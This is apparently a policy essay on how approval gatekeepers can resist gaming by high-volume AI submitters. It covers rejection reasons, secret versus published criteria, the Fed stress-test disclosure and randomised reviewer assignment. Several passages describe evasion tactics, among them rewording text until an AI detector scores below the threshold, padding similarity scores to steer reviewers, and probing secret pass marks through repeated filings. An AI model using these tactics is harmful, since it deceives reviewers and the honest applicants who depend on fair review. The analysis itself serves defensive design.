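The Rust compiler team's draft *Proposal* was also meant to save reviewers' time. It would have let them reject burdensome pull requests without defending the decision at length or arguing about it again. Its warning signs include needlessly long descriptions, code unrelated to its stated purpose, and authors who don't understand what they are changing. People do these things without AI too, but AI tools had made it much easier to produce contributions that look plausible but are unusable.

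The project went further in August 2026, when five Rust teams adopted a public policy on the use of language models for its main repository. Nelson, the policy's original author, explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) that it was needed because moderators had been working from unpublished rules and new contributors didn't know why reviewers were closing their pull requests. Reviewers may now close a pull request that breaks the policy "no questions asked", but Nelson asks them to point the contributor to a mentoring channel. The reviewing guide supplies short standard replies that name the broken rule and explain how to come back. For minor violations, the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* recommends pointing contributors to exactly what they need to do.

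This approach saves most of the reviewer's time while giving honest contributors what they need to try again. It works because the rules are public and a reply can cite them instead of repeating them.

Some journals give less. Reiter wrote *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* as an editor of the computational linguistics journal TACL, which in some months rejects two thirds of submissions without review. Reiter sees no obligation to give feedback on papers that a language model wrote or that exist only to lengthen someone's CV. That seems fair, but the editor first has to identify those papers correctly. Reiter admits that unusual papers are more likely to be quickly rejected for weak content, and TACL has a second editor check every desk rejection except those for format. The second check matters more when authors get no reasons, because they can't point out a mistake they don't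 know about.

### Withholding reasons from honest applicants

Withholding the reasons for a rejection slows an AI submitter's learning, but it can slow honest applicants more. Suppose a company's product fails one of the registry's 12 requirements, and each requirement takes a week to fix. If the rejection letter names the failed requirement, the company needs one week and one new filing. If the letter gives no reason, the company can either redo all 12, which takes 12 weeks, or redo them one at a time and file after each, which takes an average of 6.5 weeks and 6.5 filings.

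If 1,000 rejected applicants a year try one possible fix at a time, the registry receives 6,500 extra filings instead of 1,000, on top of its usual 10,000. By contrast, the operator with 500 filings a year loses only about 2% of them when reasons are withheld.

These numbers come from an invented case, and nobody seems to have measured how often applicants to a real approval process would resubmit without knowing why they were rejected. The Society for Neuroscience's warning is also a prediction. Some applicants would give up after a rejection without reasons, which would reduce the extra workload but lose some good submissions. Withholding reasons works best where filings are slow and expensive, but that is also where a blind second attempt is hardest on an honest applicant.

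The gatekeeper can often do more by rewording a reason than by dropping it. If the panel reviewing the 60-patient clinical trial writes "statistical power below 80%", the applicant can reach that number by assuming a larger effect. The panel could write instead that the trial is too small to detect the effect that earlier studies found, and ask for a source for any new estimate. This wording tells an honest applicant just as much but makes a dishonest one produce evidence that a reviewer can check. The panel could also say whether the fault needs a small repair or a new design, which would answer Marcum's objection to broad categories without revealing an exact score.

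### Who must give reasons

Many gatekeepers aren't free to withhold reasons at all. These are some of the main duties in US and EU law:

| Law | Who has the duty | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B | Lenders that refuse credit | The specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them |
| 35 U.S.C. 132 | The US Patent and Trademark Office | Reasons for every rejection, with information that helps in deciding whether to continue |
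| 5 U.S.C. 555(e) | US federal agencies that deny a written request in an agency proceeding | Prompt notice and a brief statement of the grounds |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by purely automated means | On request, meaningful information about the logic involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to make decisions about people | On request, the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
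| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Online platforms, including app stores, that remove or restrict what users post | A clear and specific statement of reasons |

Journals, private foundations and volunteer software projects usually have no such duty, though their own published policies may commit them to giving reasons.

US credit law comes close to a ready-made compromise, because it lets a lender tell applicants which factors counted against them without revealing the cut-offs. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it sends a rejection, known as an adverse action notice, it can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary advises against giving more than four reasons, and it allows a lender to write "length of residence"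 without adding that the period was too short.

The patent statute gives a patent office much less choice about what a rejection says. An examiner who rejects a claim must give the reasons and supply useful references, such as earlier patents. If the applicant persists, the office must examine the application again. The office therefore can't withhold its reasons, even if it worries that applicants will learn from them.

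A federal agency generally has to give only a brief statement of its reasons for a denial, and it doesn't have to repeat them when it merely confirms an earlier denial. That exception is useful against someone who keeps filing the same thing. Individual agencies may have stricter rules. For example, FDA regulations require the agency's rejection letters for new drugs to describe all the specific deficiencies it has identified.

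In the leading European case on automated decisions, C-203/22, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a phone contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check, and the customer asked how the check worked. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in this position are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

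Such a sentence would be especially useful to a submitter probing for the approval boundary, because it shows where that boundary lies. The ruling does leave some protection for trade secrets. An organisation that believes an explanation would expose one must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court was considering trade secrets, not gaming, so it remains unclear how much a gatekeeper could withhold on the grounds that applicants would exploit it.

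Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. RGPD's *Article 86* gives the wording, which requires that the decision have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered include those used in education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the article. Its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. A rejection that gives only a broad category is unlikely to do that.

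Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the official text in European Commission's *Article 86* places the article in Chapter IX. An organisation could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. An institution that already uses such a system would be unwise to rely on that argument.

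### Whose right it is when an AI files

Under these laws, the right to reasons belongs to the person or company on whose behalf an AI system files, not to the system itself. US credit law and 5 U.S.C. 555(e) protect companies as well as individuals, but the GDPR protects only individuals, so a company can't use it to find out why it was turned down. The Rust policy similarly holds contributors responsible for what they submit and doesn't let them blame a language model.

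A gatekeeper with a duty to give reasons therefore can't withhold them because an AI system wrote the application. It can send the rejection letter to the named applicant instead of the software account that filed the application, so that at least a responsible person receives it. The system will still usually get the reasons, because most applicants will pass them on. A filing service with 300 clients can lawfully collect 300 explanations, because each client has a separate right to one.

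EU law makes some allowance for high volume. Under the GDPR, an organisation can refuse requests that are manifestly excessive, for example because someone keeps repeating them. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to give reasons for removing "deceptive high-volume commercial content". But neither exception clearly covers an operator who files many separate and plausible applications.

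### Explain the faults but not the fraud triggers

Banks have long had to keep one kind of reason secret. US banks must report suspicious transactions to a unit of the Treasury, and federal law forbids them to tell the customer about the report or disclose anything that would reveal it. Many other countries have similar bans on "tipping off", which are meant to stop suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence. The US ban covers the report but not the underlying facts, so a bank can still discuss the transactions with the customer. Even so, innocent customers may never find out why the bank became suspicious, which would leave them unable to correct the mistake.

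Other gatekeepers can also explain every substantive fault in full and withhold only the signal that triggered a fraud check. Suppose the registry notices that laboratory photographs from 40 supposedly unrelated companies came from the same camera. It could write to each company: "We could not confirm that the tests in section 4 took place. Please send the original laboratory records." An honest company that shares a testing laboratory with the others can send its records. The letter doesn't mention the camera, so a dishonest company doesn't learn what to hide next time.

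US lenders already write this kind of letter when they give "unable to verify income" as a reason. Rust's standard reply to undisclosed AI use similarly names the broken rule but not the sign that revealed it. Rust can publish examples of those signs in its reviewing guide because it isn't trying to catch every violation. Its stated goal is to "remove plausible deniability", so that anyone who breaks the rule does so knowingly. A registry that has to detect organised fraud should keep its list of signs private.

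The reason in the letter still has to be true. Under US credit law, a lender must describe the factors it actually considered, so it can't cite a trivial fault to hide a fraud flag. Likewise, the registry should ask for the laboratory records only if it will consider them.

An operator can also learn from the request itself. One with 500 filings can compare those that led to a request with those that didn't, and may eventually work out that the camera prompted it. The registry can make this harder by sending the same request to some randomly chosen applicants who raised no suspicion. It can also wait before acting. Companies that run online games often ban cheaters in waves, some time after detecting them, so that the makers of cheating software can't easily tell what gave them away.

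The main danger inside the institution is that reviewers will write "we could not confirm this" to avoid giving a proper explanation. The registry should record what actually triggered each use of the phrase, in an auditable record like the one FASEB wants from NIH, and let a second reviewer see it if the applicant objects. The registry should also count how often reviewers use the phrase. If its share of rejections rises from 2% to 20% without a matching rise in proven fraud, reviewers are probably using it to avoid explaining ordinary decisions.

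## Decide which criteria to publish and which to keep secret

Most gatekeepers publish something about their criteria in advance, such as a list of requirements, a scoring guide or an exact formula. Opacity means keeping some or all of the decision rule secret from submitters. A gatekeeper might, for example, publish what its reviewers look at but not how much each item counts, what the pass mark is or how reviewers measure the result.

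Keeping criteria secret makes them harder to game, but it also leaves honest applicants guessing what they are. Which effect matters more depends a lot on how often a submitter files and how much each filing costs.

### Why secrecy can make applicants do all the work

Students who don't know which chapter the exam will cover have to study the whole book. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this argument to Jeremy Bentham, who made it in 1830 about civil service tests. They also describe how American law schools have gamed the U.S. News ranking, whose weights are public. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

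In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which one they find easier. If the employer announces how much it pays for each task, the worker concentrates on the easy one. Ederer and colleagues prove that no announced scheme with pay proportional to results can get both types of worker to do some of each task, even if workers can choose from a menu of schemes. The employer can instead prepare two pay schemes, one favouring each task, and pick one at random without telling the worker which. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both.

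Suppose a small company has ten days to prepare a submission for the example registry, consisting of laboratory tests and a user manual. The company is better at manuals, so a day spent on the manual earns 6 points and a day spent on tests earns 5. If the registry announces that it will average the scores for the two parts, the company does best by spending all ten days on the manual, for a score of 30. An even split would earn 27.5.

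Now suppose the registry scores only one part and tosses a coin to choose which after the company files. Spending all ten days on the manual earns either 60 points or nothing, while splitting them evenly between the manual and the tests earns 30 or 25. The averages are the same as before, but a company with a single product will probably accept 2.5 points less on average to avoid the risk of getting nothing, and so submit a product with both tests and a manual.

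The drawback is that applicants bear more risk. The employer, for example, has to pay workers more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme does better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if it doesn't much need both tasks done, or if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to split effort between the tasks.

### What is left when the submitter doesn't mind risk

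An operator with 500 submissions a year has little reason to mind risk, because the coin tosses it loses are balanced by those it wins. Over the year, it earns about 15,000 points by putting all its effort into the manual, compared with 13,750 for an even split. Uncertainty about the criteria therefore changes the behaviour of the small company, which wasn't the main threat, and may not change the operator's at all.

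But most gates only approve or reject a submission instead of awarding points, and this makes secrecy somewhat more useful. Suppose that preparing both parts properly takes ten days and always leads to approval, while preparing only the easier part takes four days and leads to approval half the time, when the coin toss favours that part. An operator who takes the shortcut needs two filings per approval on average, so each approval takes eight days of work instead of ten.

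That changes if filing is expensive. If each filing costs as much as three days' work, an approval takes the equivalent of 13 days' work for the operator who does everything and 14 for the one who cuts corners. The two break even when a filing costs as much as two days' work. Secrecy can therefore still deter a submitter that is indifferent to risk, as long as the extra rejections outweigh the work it avoids, which they don't when filing is nearly free.

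This calculation also assumes that the registry tosses the coin again for every submission, which is one of the randomised rules the next section covers. If the registry always checks the same secret part, a submitter with memory can identify it from just a few verdicts.

### How secrecy can make decisions less accurate

Secrecy can also lead the gatekeeper to make more mistakes. Hardt and colleagues assumed that applicants know the rule and showed how a gatekeeper can adjust it for the gaming it expects. Ghalme and colleagues asked what happens if the gatekeeper makes that adjustment but keeps the rule secret, so that applicants respond to their best guess instead. They define the price of opacity as

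err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where *f* is the real rule, *f̂* is what applicants believe it to be, and err is the share of applicants the gatekeeper misjudges. The first term is the error rate when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means that publishing the rule would make decisions more accurate.

The lender from the first section shows how large the loss can be. It sets its cut-off at $14,000 because only people with more than $10,000 in savings repay their loans and applicants can pad their statements by almost $4,000. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants with savings spread evenly between zero and $20,000. If it publishes the cut-off, it makes no mistakes.

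Now suppose the lender keeps the cut-off secret and applicants guess that it is $13,500. This is a good guess, because if nobody padded, it would give the wrong result for only the 25 people with savings between $13,500 and $14,000. But everyone with between $10,000 and $13,500 pads their statement to exactly $13,500, which is $500 too little. Those with between $13,500 and $14,000 think they already qualify, so they don't pad. The lender therefore rejects all 200 deserving applicants with less than $14,000, and the price of opacity is 20 percentage points.

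People who game a criterion cluster just above where they think the line is. If the real line is slightly higher, they all miss it, so a small error in the guess becomes a large error in the outcome. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose outcome changes, and prove that the gatekeeper rejects these people under secrecy but would have accepted them under transparency.

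However, the price can also be negative. The number of wrong decisions depends on which cut-off the lender uses and on whether applicants guess too low or too high:

| Cut-off | Published | Secret, applicants guess $500 too low | Secret, applicants guess $500 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,000 (allows for padding) | 0 | 200 | 25 |
| $10,000 (ignores padding) | 200 | 0 | 175 |

The cut-off that allows for padding works well when everyone knows it, but the one that ignores padding works well only if applicants underestimate it. An operator who has learned the secret $10,000 cut-off from past verdicts can get a loan for every client with more than $6,000. If the lender raises the cut-off to stop this, it turns away deserving applicants who guess too low, so no single secret cut-off suits both groups.

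Ghalme and colleagues also ran experiments on a large dataset of loan requests, in which applicants learned about the rule from people they knew. Secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections. An operator who collects the verdicts of 300 clients has far more decisions to learn from than those applicants do, so a secret rule favours the submitter it was meant to stop.

The underlying problem is that the lender doesn't know what applicants believe, so it can't set the cut-off to match. A gatekeeper that wants to keep a rule secret should at least ask a sample of past applicants what they think the rule is. If their answers are consistently wrong in one direction, secrecy is probably causing wrong decisions.

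### Rules that keep changing

Gatekeepers also revise their rules, and applicants may keep responding to the old ones. Universities, for example, often publish the cut-offs from past years but not the one they are about to use. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule has γ times the weight of the one that replaced it, where γ is between 0 and 1. Applicants respond almost entirely to the latest rule when γ is close to 0, and give nearly equal weight to all past rules when it is close to 1.

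In the worst case, the gatekeeper makes 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would if it revealed each new rule, or ten times as many at γ = 0.9, because applicants take time to catch up. At that γ, after a long history, a new rule has to be in use for seven rounds before it makes up more than half of the average. In other cases, mistakes increase with the number of different profiles that can imitate a single one. If the lender's applicants have savings in whole thousands, for example, a statement showing $14,000 could belong to someone with $11,000, $12,000, $13,000 or $14,000. Shao and colleagues also give a method that keeps the increase to roughly the product of the two factors.

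A real gatekeeper is unlikely to do this badly. The results cover only the least favourable sequence of applicants and rules without randomness. They also assume that a perfect rule exists and that applicants can see the old rules in full. In this model, a gatekeeper that found the perfect rule and never changed it would make no mistakes, even if it never announced the rule. Secrecy leads to mistakes when the gatekeeper changes the rule while applicants still act on the old one.

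The parameter γ measures how long applicants keep acting on outdated rules, not an AI submitter's memory. A capable AI system could notice a change in the verdicts and discard its old records, while people who file once a year are more likely to rely on last year's advice. A gatekeeper that tightens a requirement honest applicants can meet should therefore announce the change instead of letting them discover it.

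### Publishing part of the rule

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) compares full secrecy, full disclosure and options in between. In the paper's model, a bank chooses between a safe investment and a risky one. The bank knows how much the risky investment would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its own model. The regulator passes the bank if that estimate is above a threshold. A bank that fails has to give up the risky investment and pay a penalty. The bank always wants the risky investment, but the investment benefits society only if its value in a crisis is high enough.

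If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank makes the risky investment whenever it knows it will pass, even if it also knows the estimate is too optimistic. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to consider that it might fail. For example, if it would gain 1 from passing and lose 3 from failing, it invests only if it thinks its chance of passing is above 75%. Secrecy therefore prevents many bad investments, but also some good ones that the regulator's model might rate too low.

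Leitner and Williams find that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can choose the threshold freely. Banks still fear failing, but the regulator can make the test easier so that they go ahead with good investments. In some cases the regulator does even better by revealing a little, such as only whether its estimate is above or below a certain value. Banks that hear "below" mostly avoid the investment, so the regulator doesn't need such a strict test to discourage them. However, banks that hear "above" take too much risk.

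Full disclosure is better than secrecy, however, if banks differ enough from one another but the regulator has to use the same threshold for all of them. Many approval gates are in this position. Like the bank that needed a 75% chance, an applicant with one product may lose a year's income if it fails. An operator who gains 1 from passing and loses only 0.1 from failing has reason to file whenever the chance of passing is above 9%. No single pass mark is strict enough for the operator and also encouraging enough for the small applicant. Making frequent submitters lose more when a filing fails would bring the two applicants' incentives closer together.

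Another partial approach, which Cohen and colleagues studied in 2024, is to release a list of possible rules that includes the real one. The lender could say that its cut-off is between $13,500 and $14,500. If applicants aim for the top of the range to be safe, the lender wrongly rejects 25 deserving people, compared with 200 when applicants guess $13,500. Publishing the exact cut-off would avoid those 25 mistakes too, so in this example a range is useful mainly to a lender that has another reason to keep the number secret.

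### The Federal Reserve publishes its stress-test models

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, recently moved from partial secrecy to nearly full disclosure about its annual stress test. The test estimates how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) each large bank would have left after a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020, the results have helped set how much capital each bank must hold, so a bank that does badly has to hold more.

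According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the test combines 21 models of items such as credit card losses and trading income. The Fed used to tell banks the details of the recession scenario each February but only partly described the models. From 2019 it disclosed their general structure, the main variables and the loss rates they gave for some hypothetical loans. It withheld the full equations and coefficients that a bank would need to calculate its own result.

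The Fed didn't fully disclose its stress-test models, mainly because banks could game them. Leitner and Williams quote Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, who warned in 2016 that with full disclosure banks would take risks in areas the test didn't capture well. The banks complained that they could fail unexpectedly even after preparing carefully.

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open its models to public comment. Banking groups sued it the same month, demanding more transparency and a say in the rules. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reports that the parties then agreed to pause the case while the Fed prepared to disclose its models. In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose the new system and published the models' equations, variables and coefficients with the proposal.

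Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, welcomed the proposal. She said the test had suffered from limited transparency, large swings from year to year and no meaningful appeals process (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside experts could find faults in the models, banks could plan better and investors could judge a bank's risks more accurately. It also acknowledges that the change could delay model updates and lead the whole industry to rely on the same models.

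Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposals, set out ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expects banks to compare the Fed's models with their own and move into assets whose risks the Fed underestimates. He also expects them to make their balance sheets look safer around the test date and to buy temporary loss protection that they couldn't realistically keep in a crisis. If they all favour the same assets, the financial system becomes more fragile.

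Two of Barr's other points apply to almost any approval process. First, public comments tend to push a rule in one direction, because banks will object when a model makes them hold too much capital but not when it makes them hold too little. Second, an institution can't take back what it has published. If disclosure turns out badly, the Fed can only replace the models, and under the new process it has to publish any important change before using it. The proposal treated a change as important if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1.

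Barr also complained that the Fed admitted in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate by how much. This criticism seems fair, because the Fed had years of confidential data from the banks and could at least have simulated how they might respond.

The Fed did add some protection through timing. It proposed to base the test on each bank's balance sheet at the end of September and to release the draft recession scenario in mid-October, so that banks can't rearrange their balance sheets after seeing the scenario. A separate test of sudden losses in financial markets could use a bank's positions on any date in a full year, instead of a five-month window. Other gatekeepers can likewise publish details of their assessment only after submissions close. This works less well if the details are easy to predict, and Barr argued that the new limits on the Fed's scenarios would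 make the scenarios predictable.

In February 2026 the board decided to leave capital requirements unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that took account of public comments. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* and called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the June results had the smallest overall fall in capital since 2020. We can't tell from these results whether banks gamed the test, because the Fed had changed its models, Barr had described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards, and the results didn't affect any bank's capital requirement.

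*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board approved the final rules by 6–1 on 30 September 2026. They largely follow the proposal. According to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, banks with large trading operations will now face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr repeated that the changes would significantly weaken the test.

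Unlike most gatekeepers, the Fed tests only a few dozen firms, all of which are tested repeatedly and have large specialist staffs. The main fairness argument for publishing a rule, that it helps people who apply once and can't learn from experience, therefore hardly applies. The risk of gaming is also higher than in most approval processes because a bank can run the published models on its own portfolio as often as it likes. But the banks' complaint that they couldn't plan was reasonable, and secrecy had made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. There won't be good evidence on gaming until the Fed uses the published models to set capital requirements.

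In September 2025, Barr instead proposed separating banks' capital requirements from their stress test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Regulation would set ordinary capital requirements, and the Fed could add more for particular banks where necessary. The test could then remain partly secret and change every year without automatically changing each bank's requirement. Other gatekeepers could similarly use a secret check to decide which submissions need a closer look, and base the final decision on published criteria.

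### An earlier test that was public

The US had already tried a public stress test. From 2002 to 2008, a regulator called OFHEO used one to help set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. OFHEO had published the model in a regulation. The government had to take control of both companies in September 2008.

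Frame, Gerardi and Willen studied the model's predictions for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). They found that OFHEO had left the model and its parameters unchanged the whole time the rule was in force, while the mortgage market changed. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Each fault led the test to greatly underestimate the companies' losses.

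This supports Barr's concern about stagnation more than his concern about gaming, because a secret model that nobody updated would have made the same poor predictions. But publishing a rule in a formal regulation makes it slower to change, so a gatekeeper that does this should set a date for reviewing the rule. The gatekeeper should also compare the rule's predictions with what happened to the applicants it approved.

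### Secret detector thresholds at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS conference published a rule on AI use but kept its method of enforcement secret. In 2026, its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves. They could use AI for the underlying research, but only for copy-editing and similar minor changes to the text. They had to declare how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. Violations could lead to desk rejection, but the policy didn't mention a detector or a threshold.

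After the deadline, the organisers ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It divides a paper into short passages and reports the share that it classifies as AI-generated. NeurIPS (2026) describes what they did with the results:

| Share of passages flagged | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | Several single-author papers by the same person, or an author with another desk rejection | Rejected | 79 |
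| 50% or more | The author denied using AI or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors could prove they had followed the rule | 123 |

In total, the organisers rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, normally without a right of appeal. They asked for evidence about another 123, or 12.7%. The authors had to provide a version history with the paper before and after AI editing, and show that the AI hadn't added anything substantive.

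The organisers took some care to avoid false accusations. Pangram's standard settings classified every passage in 28.2% of the papers as AI-generated, so the organisers switched to shorter passages, which produced fewer high scores. On 159 papers from a different conference in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, no paper scored even 50% under the standard settings. The organisers also edited ten human-written samples in ways the rule allowed, and the detector flagged none, but ten samples are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of several per cent. With nearly a thousand submissions, even a 1% rate would mean about ten papers wrongly flagged.

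Keeping the threshold secret probably helped. If authors had known that 80% was the limit, they could have run their drafts through the same detector and reworded them until they scored 79%, without making the papers any more human-written. The rule itself was public, so authors who wrote their own papers didn't need the number. Authors who had used AI for heavy line editing couldn't be sure whether their papers were acceptable, and the organisers later classed that use as only borderline acceptable. The organisers could have published their list of acceptable and unacceptable uses beforehand without revealing anything about the detector.

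The organisers have now published the detector's name and version, the passage length and all the thresholds. Anyone, including the rejected authors, can examine how the organisers made their decisions, but next year's authors can use the same details to avoid detection. If the conference uses a detector again, it should assume that frequent submitters will test their papers against this one first.

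NeurIPS expects version histories to become a standard requirement. They are harder to fake than a detector score, and a conference can ask for them openly. But an AI system that keeps records of its work could generate a plausible series of drafts, so version histories may not stay hard to fake for long.

### Choosing what to publish

A useful test is to imagine that every applicant reads a criterion and does the cheapest thing that satisfies it. If the gatekeeper would be happy with the result, it should publish the criterion in full. If it would get worthless submissions that look good, it should consider secrecy. For some of the criteria that have come up so far, the test gives these answers:

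| Criterion | Cheapest way to satisfy it | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The trial has enough patients to detect the effect found in earlier studies | Recruit more patients | Everything, including how to calculate the number |
| The product passes a test that the registry runs itself | Improve the product | Everything except the particular samples the registry will use |
| Humans wrote the paper | Reword the text until the detector's score falls | The rule and examples of permitted uses, but not the detector or threshold |
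| Unrelated companies don't share laboratory photographs | Use a different camera | The duty to submit genuine records, but not the sign that triggers a check |

Before hiding a sign that is easy to fake, a gatekeeper should check whether it can ask for one that is harder to fake. The lender's cut-off is vulnerable because applicants can borrow money for a week, so the lender could ask for a year of bank statements instead. If the burden of borrowing grows in proportion to time, padding an account by $1,000 would cost 52 times as much as before, or 26 on the scale where a loan is worth 2. Applicants would then pad by no more than about $77. The lender could publish a cut-off close to $10,000, and the honest applicant with $12,000 who refuses to pad would get a loan. But some people who saved the money recently would have to wait.

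Because AI keeps making more signs easy to fake, a criterion that was safe to publish five years ago may no longer be. The gatekeeper should regularly check how hard each item on its list is to fake.

A secret criterion also needs an expiry date, because submitters can work it out by filing repeatedly. If the registry answered each filing at once, the operator who files ten times a week would find a fixed pass mark that takes seven filings to discover in less than a week. The pass mark would stay secret much longer if each filing took months. The gatekeeper should estimate how long each criterion it wants to hide would stay secret, and publish the ones that frequent submitters can work out quickly, because hiding those would leave only the honest one-time applicants guessing. The gatekeeper will also need some way to prove that it applied the remaining secret criteria equally to everyone.

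## Assign reviewers at random and rotate them

Reviewers at the same institution judge differently, so a submitter that knows who will read its next filing can write for that person. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) split about 6,000 review scores from the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which they ran, into three parts: a quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about 54% of the variation in scores came from the individual reviewer. A submitter could predict some of that 54% with a model of the specific reviewer, but not with a model of the average reviewer.

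A gatekeeper can draw a reviewer at random for each submission, move reviewers between posts on a schedule, or hide who reviewed what. Each measure takes something different from the submitter:

| Measure | What the submitter loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Knowing whose habits will matter next time | Write for the average reviewer, or file again and hope for a different one |
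| Scheduled rotation | The long useful life of what it has learned about one person | Learn the newcomer's habits, or recognise them from old records |
| Hidden identities | The link between a verdict and a person | Sort decision letters by writing style, or use leaked names |

Suppose each reviewer at the example registry checks only three of the 12 requirements, and different reviewers check different ones. An operator needs 8 to 11 verdicts from a reviewer to work out which three that reviewer checks. If one reviewer handles each field, an operator who files ten times a week in that field needs about a week. If the registry moves the reviewer only once a year, the operator can use what it learned for the remaining 51 weeks. If the registry assigns reviewers at random but names them in its letters, the operator needs at least 160 to 220 filings, or four to five months, to learn what all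 20 reviewers check, and it still doesn't know who will judge the next filing. If the letters also omit names and fixed labels such as "Reviewer 7", the operator can't tell which verdicts came from the same reviewer.

Rotation is especially weak against a submitter with persistent memory. A submitter that already has a model of all 20 reviewers only needs to work out which one is reviewing its work, and the verdicts on five well-chosen submissions could be enough. Rotation works better if it brings in reviewers the submitter hasn't dealt with before.

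None of these measures helps against habits that all reviewers share. If all 20 like polished prose, a submitter can exploit that whoever is assigned. The problem is worst with software reviewers, because drawing at random among 20 copies of the same model changes almost nothing.

### Random assignment that keeps most of the expertise

Because a plain lottery would send chemistry papers to physicists, large conferences calculate a similarity score for every pair of reviewer and paper, based on the reviewer's publications and on "bids" for papers they would like to review. They then choose the assignment with the highest total score. Anyone who understands the calculation can manipulate it. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, simulated a dishonest reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper. The reviewer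 never got the paper without bidding, but got it every time by bidding for it and against every other paper.

Submitters can also influence the similarity scores used to assign reviewers. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) cites work showing that adding background sentences matched to a chosen reviewer's papers can raise the score enough to make that assignment likely. An AI submitter could easily add such sentences to every filing.

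Jecmen and colleagues' remedy is to cap the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. Their algorithm first finds the best set of probabilities. It maximises

Σ S(r, p) · F(r, p),

where *S* is the similarity between reviewer *r* and paper *p*, and *F* is the probability that *r* reviews *p*. No *F* may exceed the cap, each paper must get its full number of reviewers, and no reviewer may get too many papers.

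The algorithm then turns these probabilities into an actual assignment. It finds a loop of undecided pairs and shifts probability around the loop until at least one pair reaches 0 or 1. It chooses the direction of each shift at random, with odds that leave every pair's overall probability unchanged. It repeats these steps until every pair is settled.

On data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, a cap of 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible similarity. The calculation took 41 seconds on average. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* puts the loss from this method at 5–15%. Both losses are in similarity scores, which are only a proxy for expertise, so we don't know how much worse the reviews would be.

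The algorithm also makes it safer to be transparent. If a conference publishes its similarity scores and a fixed assignment method, anyone can work out who reviewed each paper. With a cap, they can calculate only each reviewer's probability of being assigned to a paper.

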